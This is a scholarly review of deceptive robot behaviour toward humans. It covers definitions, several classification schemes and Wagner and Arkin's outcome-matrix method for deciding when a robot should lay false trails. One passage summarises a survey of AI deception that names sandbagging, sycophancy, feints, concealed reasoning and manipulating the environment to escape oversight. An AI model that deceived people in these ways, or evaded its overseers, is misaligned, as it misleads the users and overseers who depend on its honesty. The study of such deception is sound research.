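# Deceptive robot behaviour toward humans: its types and the computational models that produce it

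## What it means for a robot to deceive a person

Robot deception is the use of a robot's speech, movement or appearance to give a person, an animal or another robot a false impression. Roboticists have studied it for military use, games, care and rescue work, where a comforting lie might persuade a panicking victim to cooperate. The literature covers both robots whose software selects a deceptive act and robots whose design alone leads people to believe something untrue, such as that the robot is fond of them.

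*Acting Deceptively*, a 2011 article by Wagner and Arkin from the Georgia Institute of Technology, gives an example of a robot choosing to deceive. Enemy soldiers are about to overrun a military base, and a valuable robot there can hide in one of three corridors. It hides in the left corridor but leaves muddy tracks leading up to the centre one, so a soldier who follows the tracks searches the wrong corridor. The robot is the *deceiver* and the soldier is the *mark*. Although the mark in this story is a person, every mark in Wagner and Arkin's tests was another robot, real or simulated.

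### A false communication and its five steps

Wagner and Arkin borrowed their definition from biology. Bond and Robinson, in a 1988 article on the evolution of deception, described it as "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". The wording takes in deliberate and unwitting acts alike, which is why Wagner and Arkin preferred it. It fits a con man, and it fits a grasshopper whose colouring passes for rock and moss. They read five steps out of it, which in the corridor case run as follows:

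1. The robot selects a false communication, here the message that it went into the centre corridor.
2. It transmits the message by leaving muddy tracks up to that corridor.
3. The soldier receives the message, that is, sees the tracks.
4. The soldier interprets the tracks as a sign of where the robot is.
5. The interpretation influences the soldier's choice of action, and the soldier searches the centre corridor.

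The grasshopper goes through the same steps without choosing anything. Its biology produces the false colour, a bird sees it and mistakes the grasshopper for rock, and the bird doesn't attack. The steps must also happen in order. The robot's tracks can only influence the soldier's choice of corridor if the soldier notices them before choosing.

The part of the definition about benefit is harder to apply. Wagner and Arkin represent benefit as the robot's numerical gain for each pair of actions that it and the mark can choose, and they keep these numbers in a table called the outcome matrix. But they also suggest that a rescue robot may need to deceive a victim to calm them, in which case much of the benefit goes to the victim. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a systematic review of 16 studies of human-robot interaction, also list white lies in teaching,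 health care and rescue as useful applications. Bond and Robinson's definition covers such cases only if the robot's success at its task counts as a benefit to the robot.

### Definitions that require intent

Other definitions require more than a false signal with a payoff. The economists Ettinger and Jehiel, whom Wagner and Arkin discuss, define deception as choosing actions that manipulate beliefs in order to exploit the resulting wrong inferences. The philosopher Thomas Carson defines it roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. Under his definition deception must succeed, so a robot that leaves false tracks nobody sees has tried to deceive but failed. Zuckerman and colleagues require that the deceiver intend to deceive and that the target be human. By that definition, Wagner and Arkin's experiments contain no deception, because the target was always a machine.

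The grasshopper fails all of these tests. The corridor robot is harder to classify. Its program selects the false trail because of the effect it predicts on the soldier's choice. This comes close to what Ettinger and Jehiel describe, and saying so does not assume that the robot has a mind.

Esposito and colleagues argue that a robot "cannot technically deceive" because it is only an instrument of deception, and that its developers bear sole responsibility for the consequences. Much of the public seems to assign blame similarly. AIhub reported a study by Andres Rosero of George Mason University and colleagues, in which almost 500 participants rated robot deceptions and usually blamed developers and other third parties for those they found unacceptable.

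Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, focus on the person who ends up with a false belief, and argue that this can happen without anyone intending it. They discuss Paro, a furry robot seal that care homes and therapists use to comfort older people. The philosophers Sorell and Draper see no deception in Paro, because it can comfort people without anyone intentionally making them believe the seal is real. Sharkey and Sharkey grant that the manufacturers never meant to pass Paro off as an animal, but hold that if its looks and behaviour lead someone to think that it feels or understands, that person is still deceived. They point to people with dementia who mistake therapy dolls for real babies, try to feed them and offer them their own beds, even though the makers designed the dolls as children's toys.

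The doll example also shows the weakness of the position, since by this standard almost any object can deceive somebody. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, judge deception by the robot's design instead. They find no deception in the design of a robot vacuum cleaner that looks and acts like a machine, even if a person gives it a name. If it has humanlike features or speaks of its own thoughts, they consider the design deceptive, whether or not the designer intended it. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's general definition of deception as a deliberate act.

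Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* starts with a definition that is just as broad, in which a robot deceives whenever its speech, behaviour or appearance creates a false or misleading impression. His considered definition requires the robot to use a signal in a way that violates people's usual expectations of it, and to do so for an ulterior end, either its own or a third party's. He drops the philosophers' usual requirements about the deceiver's beliefs and intentions, because robots are alleged to deceive people about whether they have any. Since the ulterior end may belong to the robot's makers, Danaher recommends asking whose motives a deceptive robot's signals really serve.

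The Sharkeys regard a robot's apparent affection as an illusion. Danaher argues instead that a display of feeling is not deceptive merely because a robot makes it, since outward behaviour, if consistent and complete enough, is the best evidence anyone has of another's feelings.

The dispute over definitions matters less for robots whose software selects deceptive acts. The designers of such software intend to create false impressions, so the deception is intentional even though the program chooses when and how to deceive. The choice of definition mainly affects whether robots like Paro count as deceptive, because nobody intended the false belief.

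### Showing the false and hiding the truth

In *Cheating*, which draws on animals, armies and confidence tricks, Bell and Whaley divide all deception into hiding the real and showing the false, with three tactics under each. Esposito and colleagues apply this division to robots and combine it with a taxonomy by Shim and Arkin, who sort robot deceptions by target, purpose and method.

*Masking* makes the real thing blend into its surroundings or disappear. Bell and Whaley describe a Soviet submarine that sailed towards Cuba directly beneath a merchant ship, whose noise covered the submarine's. A robot masks a camera by carrying it where nobody will notice it.

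*Repackaging* leaves a thing in view but makes it look like something else, as when an armed ship passes for a small freighter. A robot companion for children could similarly disguise a data collector as a playmate. Sharkey and Sharkey warn that a child who takes such a device for a friend may confide in it, unaware that others might share what it hears or use it to influence what the child buys.

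*Dazzling* is used when the target already knows that something is there, so the deceiver can only confuse them about it. In 1944, General Patton's planners could not hide his Third Army's movement from the Germans, so they sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", only one of which was real. The robot at the base could similarly dazzle a pursuer by leaving tracks to one corridor, making a noise in another and placing a heat source in the third.

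The first way of showing the false is *mimicking*, which means copying one or more features of something real. A duck call copies only a duck's sound, but that is enough to attract ducks to a pond. The robot Paro copies a seal's fur and shape.

*Inventing* means creating an alternative reality. During the Second World War, the British let a dead body wash up on the Spanish coast, passed off as an officer who had never existed, with false papers for the Germans to find. Danaher imagines a diagnostic robot that misleads patients about their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment, which would mean inventing an illness.

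*Decoying* diverts attention when the mark knows that something is going on. When a predator finds a bird's nest, for example, the bird flutters away as if injured and leads the predator away. The muddy tracks are also a decoy, since the soldiers know that the robot is hiding somewhere and the trail draws their attention to the wrong place. In an example with a human mark, *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) describes a robot that imitates the street vendors who tease their customers with the cone. The robot playfully misleads a person while handing over a cone-shaped object, but the person always gets it in the end.

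These tactics are harder to separate than their names suggest. Bell and Whaley class an insect that escapes attention by looking like bark as repackaged, but a praying mantis that lures prey by looking like a stick as mimicking. The resemblance is much the same in both cases, and the classification depends on what the animal gains from it. They add that all showing involves hiding, though hiding almost never involves showing. Danaher discusses an example from Kaminsky and colleagues in which a robot turns its eyes away from a person while a concealed camera keeps recording. The robot hides the truth by concealing the camera and shows something false by averting its gaze, and each tactic helps the other.

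Showing the false is also hard to distinguish from hiding the truth in language. Babel and colleagues hold that a humanlike face shows the false, while a chatbot that says "I think" hides the truth that it is performing statistical calculations. But the phrase could also be said to show the false, because it suggests a thinker who is not there. Esposito and colleagues offer a workable rule for speech, in which outright lies show the false, and omissions, concealment and equivocation hide the truth. A robot can also do both with its body, either by making a gesture or taking a path that people are likely to misread, or by withholding a movement they would rely on to understand the situation.

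### Modelling the mark

Any of these tactics may work on one mark and fail on another. Colour camouflage can hide a robot from a soldier's eyes, but it will not fool a pursuer that relies on infrared sensing. Wagner and Arkin's central thesis is that a robot needs specific knowledge of the individual mark to deceive effectively. Their robot stores this knowledge in a *partner model*, which describes the mark's features, possible actions, and gains and losses from each outcome. Before it lays a trail, the robot uses the model to predict what the mark would conclude from tracks, a sound or a heat source, and therefore where the mark would search. Arkin, in *Robots that Need to Mislead*, describes partner modelling as a simplistic view of theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs and aims to others.

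Wagner and Arkin tested the thesis in simulated games of hide-and-seek between robots. The seekers had different combinations of infrared, hearing and vision, or no sensors at all. The hider could ask up to three yes-or-no questions about them, which the seeker answered honestly. The hider escaped in 78 percent of games when it asked nothing and in 95 percent when it asked all three questions. A seeker that guesses blindly among three corridors misses two times in three, so luck accounts for much of both figures, but the increase is evidence that knowing more about the seeker helps the hider deceive it. Seekers with more sensors were in general easier to mislead because they could detect more of the false signals, while a seeker with none searched at random and could not be misled. The honest answers made the hider's task easier than it would be in the field, where a robot would have to work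 out from a pursuer's appearance what the pursuer could sense. Wagner and Arkin did not attempt that.

Wagner and Arkin argue that the knowledge needed for deception can be tacit. A camouflaged grasshopper has no model of anybody, but its colours suit the perception of the animals that hunt it. With explicit models, the reasoning can continue without end. The soldier may suspect that muddy tracks are fake, the robot may know of the suspicion, the soldier may know that it knows, and so on. The simulated games avoided this problem because each was a single encounter in which neither side learned from earlier ones. Arkin accepts that deception over longer periods would need far more sophisticated models of the mark.

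The corridor robot is an *individual-level* case because one robot chooses its own deceptive act. Wagner and Arkin recount 2007 experiments in which Dario Floreano and colleagues evolved populations of robots. When the robots in a colony were genetically dissimilar and selection favoured individuals over colonies, they evolved to signal that they were near food when they were not. These signals deceived other robots and spread through selection over generations, with little or no planning by the robots that sent them.

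## How deceptive robot behaviours are classified

Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin proposed a taxonomy of robot deception in *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (2013), where "HRI" stands for human-robot interaction. By their account, the field then had no basic definitions or metrics of robot deception. Their taxonomy puts Wagner and Arkin's corridor robot and Floreano's evolved robots in the same class, although they come to deceive in very different ways. Other researchers have since classified deceptions by what the false impression is about, what the robot does, and how human the robot claims to be.

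### The mark, the beneficiary and the means

Shim and Arkin's taxonomy classifies robot deception along three dimensions. One dimension is whether the mark, the one being deceived, is human or nonhuman, such as an animal or another robot. Another is whether the deception serves the robot (*self-oriented*) or the mark (*other-oriented*). Shim's web page *Robot Deception* credits this distinction to the psychologist DePaulo and gives the white lie "you look great today!" as an example of deceiving people for their own good.

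A robot's means of deception are either *physical* or *behavioural*. Physical deception works through the robot's body and involves little cognitive or behavioural complexity. Behavioural deception works through the robot's mental representations and behaviour, and is more complex. A mental representation could be stored data about the mark (the one being deceived), like Wagner and Arkin's partner model.

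The three dimensions have two options each, which gives eight types, each with a three-letter code. H-S-P, for example, stands for a robot that deceives a human, for its own benefit, by physical means. In the table below, entries in italics are illustrations that fit the definitions, and the others are robots that Shim and Arkin themselves classified.

| Type | Mark | Beneficiary | Means | Example |
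|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-S-P | Human | Robot | Physical | A soft robot from Harvard University that changes colour to match its surroundings |
| H-S-B | Human | Robot | Behavioural | Terada and Ito's robot, which moved slowly and then suddenly fast |
| H-O-P | Human | Mark | Physical | *A furry robot that comforts a person who takes it for a live animal* |
| H-O-B | Human | Mark | Behavioural | A therapy robot by Brewer and colleagues that showed patients less force than they were exerting, so that they pushed harder |
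| N-S-P | Nonhuman | Robot | Physical | *A robot whose paint hides it from another robot's camera* |
| N-S-B | Nonhuman | Robot | Behavioural | Wagner and Arkin's hiding robot, Floreano's evolved robots, and robots modelled on squirrels and mobbing birds |
| N-O-P | Nonhuman | Mark | Physical | *A robot shaped like a parent bird that calms an orphaned chick* |
| N-O-B | Nonhuman | Mark | Behavioural | A robot sheepdog |

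Shim and Arkin noticed that nearly all earlier research dealt with self-oriented deception, and they thought social robots would need other-oriented deception. In *Other-oriented Robot Deception* (2016), they use this term for benevolent deception and look for situations in which a robot's deceptive feedback might help people.

Shim and Arkin classify deception by whether it benefits the robot or the one deceived, which leaves no category for deception that benefits a third party. They call the sheepdog's deception other-oriented because it deceives sheep to control the flock, but this control benefits the farmer, and it is not obvious what the sheep gain.

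A robot's deception can also be classified differently depending on whether the experimenters' aim or the robot's aim within the game is considered. A robot at Yale University cheated people at rock-paper-scissors, and they became more engaged in the game. Shim and Arkin go by the experimenters' aim and list it among the robots whose deception benefits the human partner. Esposito and colleagues class the same robot's cheating as self-oriented, presumably because it cheats to win.

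### What the false impression is about

Shim and Arkin's dimensions leave out what the mark comes to believe. Danaher builds his classification on this. A deceptive signal, he argues, can be about the world outside the robot or about the robot itself. If it is about the robot, it can either claim something that the robot lacks or conceal something that it has. He therefore distinguishes three categories:

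- *External state deception* concerns the outside world, as when a diagnostic robot misinforms a patient about their health.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests that the robot has a capacity or internal state that it lacks, as when a robot seems to look at someone but cannot see.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals a capacity or internal state that the robot has, as when a robot averts its eyes while a concealed camera keeps recording.

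Superficial and hidden state deception can occur separately. If the robot with the concealed camera can also see with its eyes, it hides one capacity without appearing to have one it lacks.

In Danaher's view, external state deception raises no special ethical problem. If it would be wrong for a doctor to invent an illness, it is wrong for a robot too, though it may be harder to decide who is responsible for the robot's lie.

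Danaher doubts that superficial state deception is usually deception at all, because he treats outward behaviour as evidence of feelings, a view he calls *ethical behaviourism*. He argues that a robot's lack of living tissue or a brain should not outweigh consistent behaviour, though a critic might cite either to deny that a whimpering robot has feelings as a whimpering dog does. Some people lack much of the usual brain tissue yet act like anyone else, and nobody dismisses their feelings as fake.

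Under ethical behaviourism, a robot's appearance can still mislead. A signal is deceptive when it conflicts with the robot's other behaviour. For example, painted eyes do not show that a robot can see, but a person can check by asking it to describe their clothes or by watching whether its gaze follows them around the room.

Danaher treats hidden state deception as betrayal, using an account by the philosopher Avishai Margalit. Margalit distinguishes *thin* relations, such as a market exchange, from *thick* relations, such as family and friendship. People in a thick relation share memories and a sense of belonging, and they owe each other loyalty. One betrays the other by giving them good reason to reconsider what the relation meant. Betrayal usually involves a third party, as when someone reassures a spouse while having an affair.

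Danaher argues that some robots enter thick relations with people, because companies market them as companions, friends and carers, and a robot that shares someone's daily life can build up a history with them. If such a robot secretly films its owner for a marketing company, it betrays the owner by exploiting the signs of friendship they trusted. A robot that makes coffee in a café may only ever have thin relations with its customers, so secretly filming them would not be a betrayal.

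How a deceptive behaviour is classified has practical consequences. Isaac and Bridewell, whose account Danaher adapts, accept robot deception when it serves a greater good. Danaher thinks this is a reasonable general rule, but that loyalty in a thick relation should be harder to override.

Danaher's argument works only if the relation between person and robot is real. The sociologist Sherry Turkle holds that simulated love is never love, and if she is right, the robot has no thick relation to betray. Danaher accepts this dependence and calls it an irony of his view, since hidden state deception is especially disturbing only if superficial states are not deceptive in themselves. Margalit suggests at one point that only humans have thick relations. Danaher also concedes that a companion robot could damage a thick relation by constantly giving bad advice, which is external state deception. Betrayal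 therefore depends more on the relation between robot and person than on which of the three categories of deception is involved.

Sætra, as summarised by Esposito and colleagues, classifies deception by its effect on the person. In *full deception*, the person believes both consciously and subconsciously that the robot is something other than a machine, such as a human or an animal. In *partial deception*, the person knows that the robot is a machine but subconsciously reacts to it as if it were alive. People react similarly to posters with eyes on them, which can reduce antisocial behaviour.

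Sætra objects to how Danaher separates superficial states from hidden ones, because people often infer hidden states from superficial ones. For example, someone who sees a robot look away infers that it has stopped watching. Sætra concludes that both kinds of deception can be betrayal, and that the ethics should focus on the deceived person rather than the deceiver.

The objection is right about how such deception works, since even Danaher's hidden states need a surface signal to conceal them. But his distinction still separates robots that can do less than they seem to from robots that can do more. A robot that exaggerates its strength belongs to the first group, and one that plays down its speed belongs to the second. A person would need to guard against the two in different ways.

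### A combined scheme for experiments with people

Esposito and colleagues agree with Sætra and, in their review, merge superficial and hidden states into *robotic state deception*, which they contrast with external state deception. Within each type they separate speech from non-verbal behaviour, then classify the deception by Shim and Arkin's beneficiary and means and by the tactics on Bell and Whaley's list. The target is always human because they excluded studies in which robots deceived only other robots. They mostly use the term *mental* for what Shim and Arkin call behavioural deception.

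In the largest group, which consists of six studies, robots lied about external states. One robot, for example, denied its mistakes and blamed a human collaborator. In their review, Esposito and colleagues class all six as mental deception by inventing. In other experiments, robots lied about themselves by claiming to want things, pretending to have emotions when they apologised, or saying they shared a user's taste in exercise. Esposito and colleagues class these lies as mental deception too.

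It does the same with non-verbal displays of emotion, such as false smiles and cheerful voices, which it treats as mimicking because the robot copies human expressions. It classifies deception by motion as physical and self-oriented. This group includes Terada and Ito's robot, which suddenly sped up, and three studies in which a robot's path suggested that it was heading for a decoy goal instead of its real one.

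Some studies fit the scheme poorly. In a memory card game, a robot gave wrong suggestions that helped neither itself nor the player. In a driving simulation, a robot's lies about speeding neither helped nor harmed either party. Esposito and colleagues could not classify these lies as self-oriented or other-oriented. Researchers had the robots lie to test the effect on people's trust, so the lies again served a third party's purpose.

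Shim and Arkin's 2016 experiment correctly appears under two headings, because a single gesture can belong to more than one category. Their robot made a gesture of happy surprise at people's performance in a task, even when they had answered wrongly more than twice. The gesture gave false feedback about how well the person was doing, which is an external state, and displayed an emotion, which is a state of the robot.

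### Classifications by behaviour

A robot that leaves tracks and a robot that bluffs need quite different programs, though they can share a class in Shim and Arkin's taxonomy. Arkin's own summary of his research for the US Navy sorts deception by what the robot does, and distinguishes three cases:

1. A robot *evades capture by false communication*, as in the hide-and-seek experiments.
2. A robot uses *misdirection* by changing its routine. Arkin's model is the squirrel, which visits empty food stores when a rival is near, so that the rival looks there for nuts.
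3. A robot *feigns strength*, like a weak bird that joins a mob to harass a predator.

All three behaviours are N-S-B in Shim and Arkin's taxonomy, meaning that the target is nonhuman, the deception benefits the deceiver, and the method is behavioural. Evading capture and misdirection both give the target a false belief about where something is, so they can count as *misleading* in a narrow sense. The hiding robot does this with false evidence and the squirrel by changing its routine. Arkin's list describes his laboratory's projects, so it does not cover speech, false emotion or feints.

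In *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) survey a much wider range of systems, most of them software, and distinguish three classes of deception. In *behavioural-signalling deception*, a system misleads people through its language, actions or displayed abilities. In *internal process deception*, it distorts or conceals its reasoning. In *goal-environment deception*, it manipulates its surroundings or other systems to escape oversight. A single episode can belong to several classes.

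The signalling class has five forms. *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance, and *bluffing*, its opposite, is exaggerating what the system knows or can do. A *feint* displays a false intention to draw attention away from the real one. *Sycophancy* puts a user's approval before accuracy, and *obfuscation* hides misinformation in complex, authoritative-sounding output. The survey gives poker programs as its examples of bluffing and AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft II, as its example of a feint. According to Chen and colleagues, AlphaStar exploited the game's limits on what players can see to show false troop positions while concealing its real attack.

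The category names fit robots reasonably well. For example, a robot arm that reaches towards one cup before taking another also displays a false intention. The poker and StarCraft examples are weaker evidence about robots, because neither game requires a program to deceive anyone through physical movement.

Chen and colleagues' definition, like Bond and Robinson's, has difficulty accounting for helpful deception because it requires the mark's response to bring the deceiver an actual or potential gain.

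### Deception by humanlike and animal-like design

In Arkin's three cases the robot does something false, but a robot can also mislead people by looking or sounding like a person. Babel and colleagues propose four levels of this *anthropomorphic deception*, based on whether the robot claims humanlikeness, agency (acting independently towards goals) and selfhood (a lasting identity with feelings and desires of its own).

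- *Level 0* involves none of these claims. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner belongs here.
- *Level 1* is transparent. The robot has humanlike features but reminds people that it is a machine.
- *Level 2* is implicit. The robot also claims agency, for example by telling someone "I believe in you! Keep going!", and does not correct users who read more into it.
- *Level 3* is explicit. The robot claims selfhood, for example by expressing love or sadness.

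Each level includes the claims of the one below. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" goes directly from Level 0 to Level 3 because it speaks like a human, calls itself "I" and claims to have a feeling. If it adds that it is only a robot and cannot love, it drops to Level 1.

Babel and colleagues think Level 1 should be standard for most uses. They would allow Level 2 only for a strong reason, such as better learning or healthier habits, and Level 3 only in rare cases, such as preventing a suicide. They warn that Level 3 may conflict with the European Union's AI Act, which bans harmful manipulation and requires systems to disclose that they are AI. At every level, they want informed consent from the user or a guardian.

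Babel and colleagues applied the levels to three earlier experiments. In one, a small humanoid robot called NAO tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. When it cited "my computer vision system", the word "my" suggested agency (Level 2), but the sentence also reminded people that the robot was a machine (Level 1). When it said that using its guess would make it happy, it approached Level 3. The level can therefore change from one sentence to the next. Babel and colleagues present the framework as a preliminary draft and have yet to find out which levels people consider acceptable.

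To apply the levels, a designer would want to know which features make people believe something false. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, looked for evidence of this in 26 studies with 558 participants. The studies used 21 robots, including 12 shaped like animals or other living things and 8 shaped like humans. Wang and colleagues found three categories of design cue that might contribute to deception and one that might break the illusion, but there was too little evidence to determine which specific cues deceive people. They also identified six patterns in how participants responded, but existing definitions of robotic deception made it hard to tell when a response was a sign of deception.

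Some of the false impressions may have come from the staff. Thirteen studies reported how staff described the robot while participants interacted with it. In five, staff kept up the illusion of life, for instance by saying that the robot loved the person. In eight, they explained what it was or took a neutral approach, and some studies contained both. Only seven studies described how staff first introduced the robot. In four, they clearly identified it as a robot, but in one a caregiver presented it much like a human baby. None of the 26 studies reported a debriefing. The same robot might deceive one person and not another depending on what the staff said, so a classification based only on the robot's design would miss the staff's role.

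Wang and colleagues propose a dual-process interpretation to distinguish deception from anthropomorphism and emotional engagement. Dual-process theories in psychology separate quick, automatic reactions from slower, reflective judgement. Sætra's partial deception involves a similar split between reacting and believing. A person who strokes a robot cat while knowing that it is a machine still reacts to it as a cat. Whether that person is deceived depends on whether an automatic reaction can count as a false belief.

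Wang and colleagues describe Dresser's ranking of the ways human carers deceive, which begins with distraction and redirection, which go along with a person's existing beliefs, and ends with outright lies, which only the need to prevent serious harm can justify. Shim and Arkin's taxonomy has no comparable scale, so an evasive answer and a flat lie told to the same person for the same benefit would have the same code.

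### Five behaviours on each scheme

The next table shows how five behaviours are classified under all seven schemes. Classifications in italics are inferred from a scheme's definitions, and the rest come from the named researchers' own examples or categories.

| Scheme | Misleading | Feigning strength | Feint | False feedback | False emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shim and Arkin | N-S-B | N-S-B | *H-S-B or H-S-P* | H-O-B | *H-O-B or H-S-B* |
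| Danaher | *External state* | *Superficial state* | *Superficial and hidden state* | External state | Superficial state, but usually not real deception |
| Sætra | *No place* | *No place* | *No place* | *No place* | Partial, or full if the person takes the robot for a living thing |
| Esposito and colleagues | *External state, self-oriented* | *Robotic state, self-oriented* | Robotic state, self-oriented, physical | External state, other-oriented, mental | Robotic state, self- or other-oriented, mental |
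| Arkin | Evading capture, misdirection | Feigning strength | *Closest to misdirection* | *No place* | *No place* |
| Chen and colleagues | *Closest to a feint* | Bluff | Feint | *Sycophancy, if the aim is approval* | *Signalling, if the robot gains* |
| Babel and colleagues | *Outside the levels* | *Outside the levels* | *Unclear* | *Depends on the wording* | Level 3, if the robot claims to feel it |

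Misleading is harder to place in Danaher's scheme than the table suggests. A squirrel's food store is clearly external to the squirrel, but the corridor robot misleads the soldier about its own position, which is neither a capacity nor an internal state, and is not exactly external to the robot either. External state deception is the closest fit.

A feint is both superficial and hidden state deception. The robot falsely suggests that it intends to reach a decoy goal and conceals its intention to reach the real one. Esposito and colleagues merge these two types into robotic state deception, so a feint can be classified without choosing between them. But the merged category loses information when a robot misrepresents its strength, because it does not distinguish a robot that feigns strength from one that hides it.

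It is unclear how feints fit into Babel and colleagues' levels. Under their framework, a vacuum cleaner's ordinary movement makes no claim to humanlikeness, but a speechless robot that moves to communicate a goal does make one. A feint communicates a goal, although a false one, so even a plain industrial arm would claim humanlikeness whenever it feinted, which seems strange.

### The suddenly fast robot

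Terada and Ito's robot moved more slowly than it could, then suddenly moved faster than people expected. The slow movement created a false impression of the robot's speed, which the burst exposed. The classification schemes mostly agree about what was false. In Danaher's terms, this is hidden state deception, because the slow movement conceals an ability. Esposito and colleagues call it masking, a way of hiding the truth. It also resembles sandbagging, though Chen and colleagues use that word mainly for systems that underperform in tests or training.

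Both classifications say the robot deceives a human for a self-oriented purpose, but they differ on the means. Shim and Arkin class the means as behavioural, emphasising that the robot's behaviour changed contrary to the person's expectations. Esposito and colleagues use the same two categories, physical and behavioural, but class it as physical.

The conflict arises because Shim and Arkin's definition depends both on whether the robot deceives through its body and on how complex the processing behind the deception is. Both criteria classify camouflage paint the same way, since it is part of the body and requires no processing. They can classify a change of speed differently, because the robot deceives by moving its body, but the deception is also a behaviour that unfolds over time. A programmer could produce it with one simple instruction to speed up at a fixed moment. The robot could also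 work out what the person expects and choose when to speed up accordingly, which requires more complex processing, though a spectator might see exactly the same movement.

Esposito and colleagues classify other behaviours no more consistently. The Yale robot cheats at rock-paper-scissors either by changing its hand gesture, which they class as physical deception, or by misreporting its move aloud, which they class as mental, although both serve the same purpose in the same game. They also class the gesture of happy surprise as mental, even though the robot makes it with its body. In practice, they seem to separate motion from speech and emotion, however complex the program is.

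Complexity is even harder to use as a basis for classification because, as Wagner and Arkin point out, a robot's knowledge of the mark (the target of the deception) can be tacit. This knowledge can be built into the robot's surface, written into a fixed script or stored in a partner model, and observers may not be able to tell which from the robot's behaviour. Even the Harvard robot, the standard example of physical deception, has to change colour to match each new background, so its deception involves behaviour as well as appearance.

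Babel and colleagues do not separate appearance from behaviour within their levels, because they regard humanlikeness as a combination of the two. This makes sense for judging a robot's overall impression on a person. However, anyone designing or testing a deceptive robot would find it more useful to record separately what the deceived person perceives (appearance, movement, gesture or speech) and how the robot selects the act (fixed design, script or calculation). Terada and Ito's robot would then count as deceiving by movement, and a change to its program could alter how it selects the act without altering what the person sees.

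## Misleading by false trails and decoy visits

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology built two models in which a single robot misleads an opponent about where something is. Wagner and Arkin's robot calculates which false signal would send its pursuer to the wrong place, then lays muddy tracks to the wrong corridor. Shim and Arkin's robot, which guards stored supplies, follows a simpler rule based on squirrels' behaviour and visits empty stores instead of full ones when a competitor is near.

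### The outcome matrix

Wagner and Arkin's model starts from the outcome matrix, a table of gains and losses for every pair of actions. Game theorists use the same kind of table, but Wagner and Arkin took theirs from interdependence theory, the psychologists Kelley and Thibaut's account of how people adjust their behaviour to the rewards and costs they see in a situation. Each number in the table is a reward minus a cost and has no unit.

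In the corridor example, the robot gets +10 if the soldier searches the wrong corridor and −10 if the soldier finds it. The soldier's outcomes are the reverse. Wagner and Arkin chose the value of 10 arbitrarily. Each cell below gives the robot's outcome first and the soldier's second.

| | Robot hides left | Robot hides centre | Robot hides right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier searches left | −10, +10 | +10, −10 | +10, −10 |
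| Soldier searches centre | +10, −10 | −10, +10 | +10, −10 |
| Soldier searches right | +10, −10 | +10, −10 | −10, +10 |

Such a table is easy to fill in for a game but hard for most real encounters. Wagner and Arkin (2008), in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, assume that the robot has some way to build an accurate one. They add that the exact numbers often matter less than how they compare, since it is usually enough to know which action scores highest.

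### Measuring dependence and conflict

The robot calculates two properties of the situation from the matrix. *Interdependence* is how much one party's outcomes depend on the other's actions. *Correspondence* is how far outcomes that are good for one party are also good for the other.

Both calculations begin by splitting the variation in each party's outcomes into three parts. When each party has two possible actions, the parts are:

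- *S*, self control: the party's average outcome under its own first action, minus its average under its own second action.
- *P*, partner control: the party's average outcome under the other party's first action, minus its average under the other party's second action.
- *J*, joint control: the party's average outcome when both choose their first action or both choose their second, minus its average when they choose differently.

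With capital letters for the robot's values and small letters for the mark's, the formulas are:

Interdependence (for the robot) = (P² + J²) / (S² + P² + J²)

Correspondence = 2(S·p + s·P + J·j) / (S² + P² + J² + s² + p² + j²)

Interdependence runs from 0, when nothing the mark does affects the robot, to 1, when the robot's own choice makes no difference by itself. Correspondence runs from −1 (complete conflict) to +1 (complete agreement). The term S·p multiplies the effect of the robot's choice on the robot by its effect on the mark, so the product is negative if the choice helps one and harms the other.

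In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two players can cooperate or refuse. In Wagner and Arkin's version, each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 4 if both refuse. If only one refuses, that player gets 12 and the other gets 0. A player averages 4 by cooperating and 8 by refusing, so S is −4. A player averages 10 when the partner cooperates and 2 when the partner refuses, so P is 8. Players average 6 whether their choices match or differ, so J is 0. Interdependence is therefore 64/80, or 0.8, and correspondence is −128/160, or −0.8.

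Hide-and-seek between two corridors, again with outcomes of plus and minus 10, is more extreme. Neither player's choice alone affects either player's average outcome, because outcomes depend only on whether the two choose the same corridor. S and P are therefore 0 for both players, while J is −20 for the hider and +20 for the seeker. Interdependence is 1, the highest possible value, and correspondence is −1, which indicates the greatest possible conflict.

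Wagner and Arkin first used these measures to help robots cooperate. In a simulated chemical accident, an autonomous robot cleaned up hazards while Wagner steered another robot that rescued victims. In 30 trials, the robots gained something only if both chose the same task. The combined outcome was 282 when the autonomous robot used the measures to choose its action, and 173 when it always chose the action with the highest possible outcome for itself. When the tasks were independent, the combined outcome was 532 with both methods, as expected.

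### Deciding whether to deceive

Wagner and Arkin (2009) argue that people may judge a robot to be unreliable or malicious if it deceives too often, but that a robot that cannot deceive may not survive a conflict. Their robot therefore checks whether a situation warrants deception before deceiving anyone.

Wagner and Arkin's check for whether deception is warranted has two conditions, which they derive from Bond and Robinson's definition of deception as a false communication that benefits the communicator. The robot's outcomes must depend heavily on the mark, because otherwise the robot would gain little by changing what the mark does. The two parties' outcomes must also conflict, because otherwise an honest signal would serve the robot just as well. In Wagner and Arkin's examples, deception is warranted if interdependence is above 0.49 and correspondence is below −0.33. They treat these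 thresholds as constants that a designer sets for each application.

They tried the test on five standard situations:

| Situation | Interdependence | Correspondence | Deception warranted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative: both do best by working together | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Competitive: one player's gain is the other's loss | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Trust: cooperating is best unless the other player refuses | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
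| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken: each chooses between a safe and a risky action | 1.0 | 0.2 | Depends on the values |

Wagner and Arkin consider these answers close to ordinary human practice, since teammates rarely deceive each other and poker players often do. They class chicken as a borderline case because the answer depends on how much more the risky action can gain. However, the test rules out deception for the chicken matrix they give, since its correspondence of 0.2 is well above the threshold. The competitive situation passes only narrowly, and an interdependence threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.49 would have excluded it.

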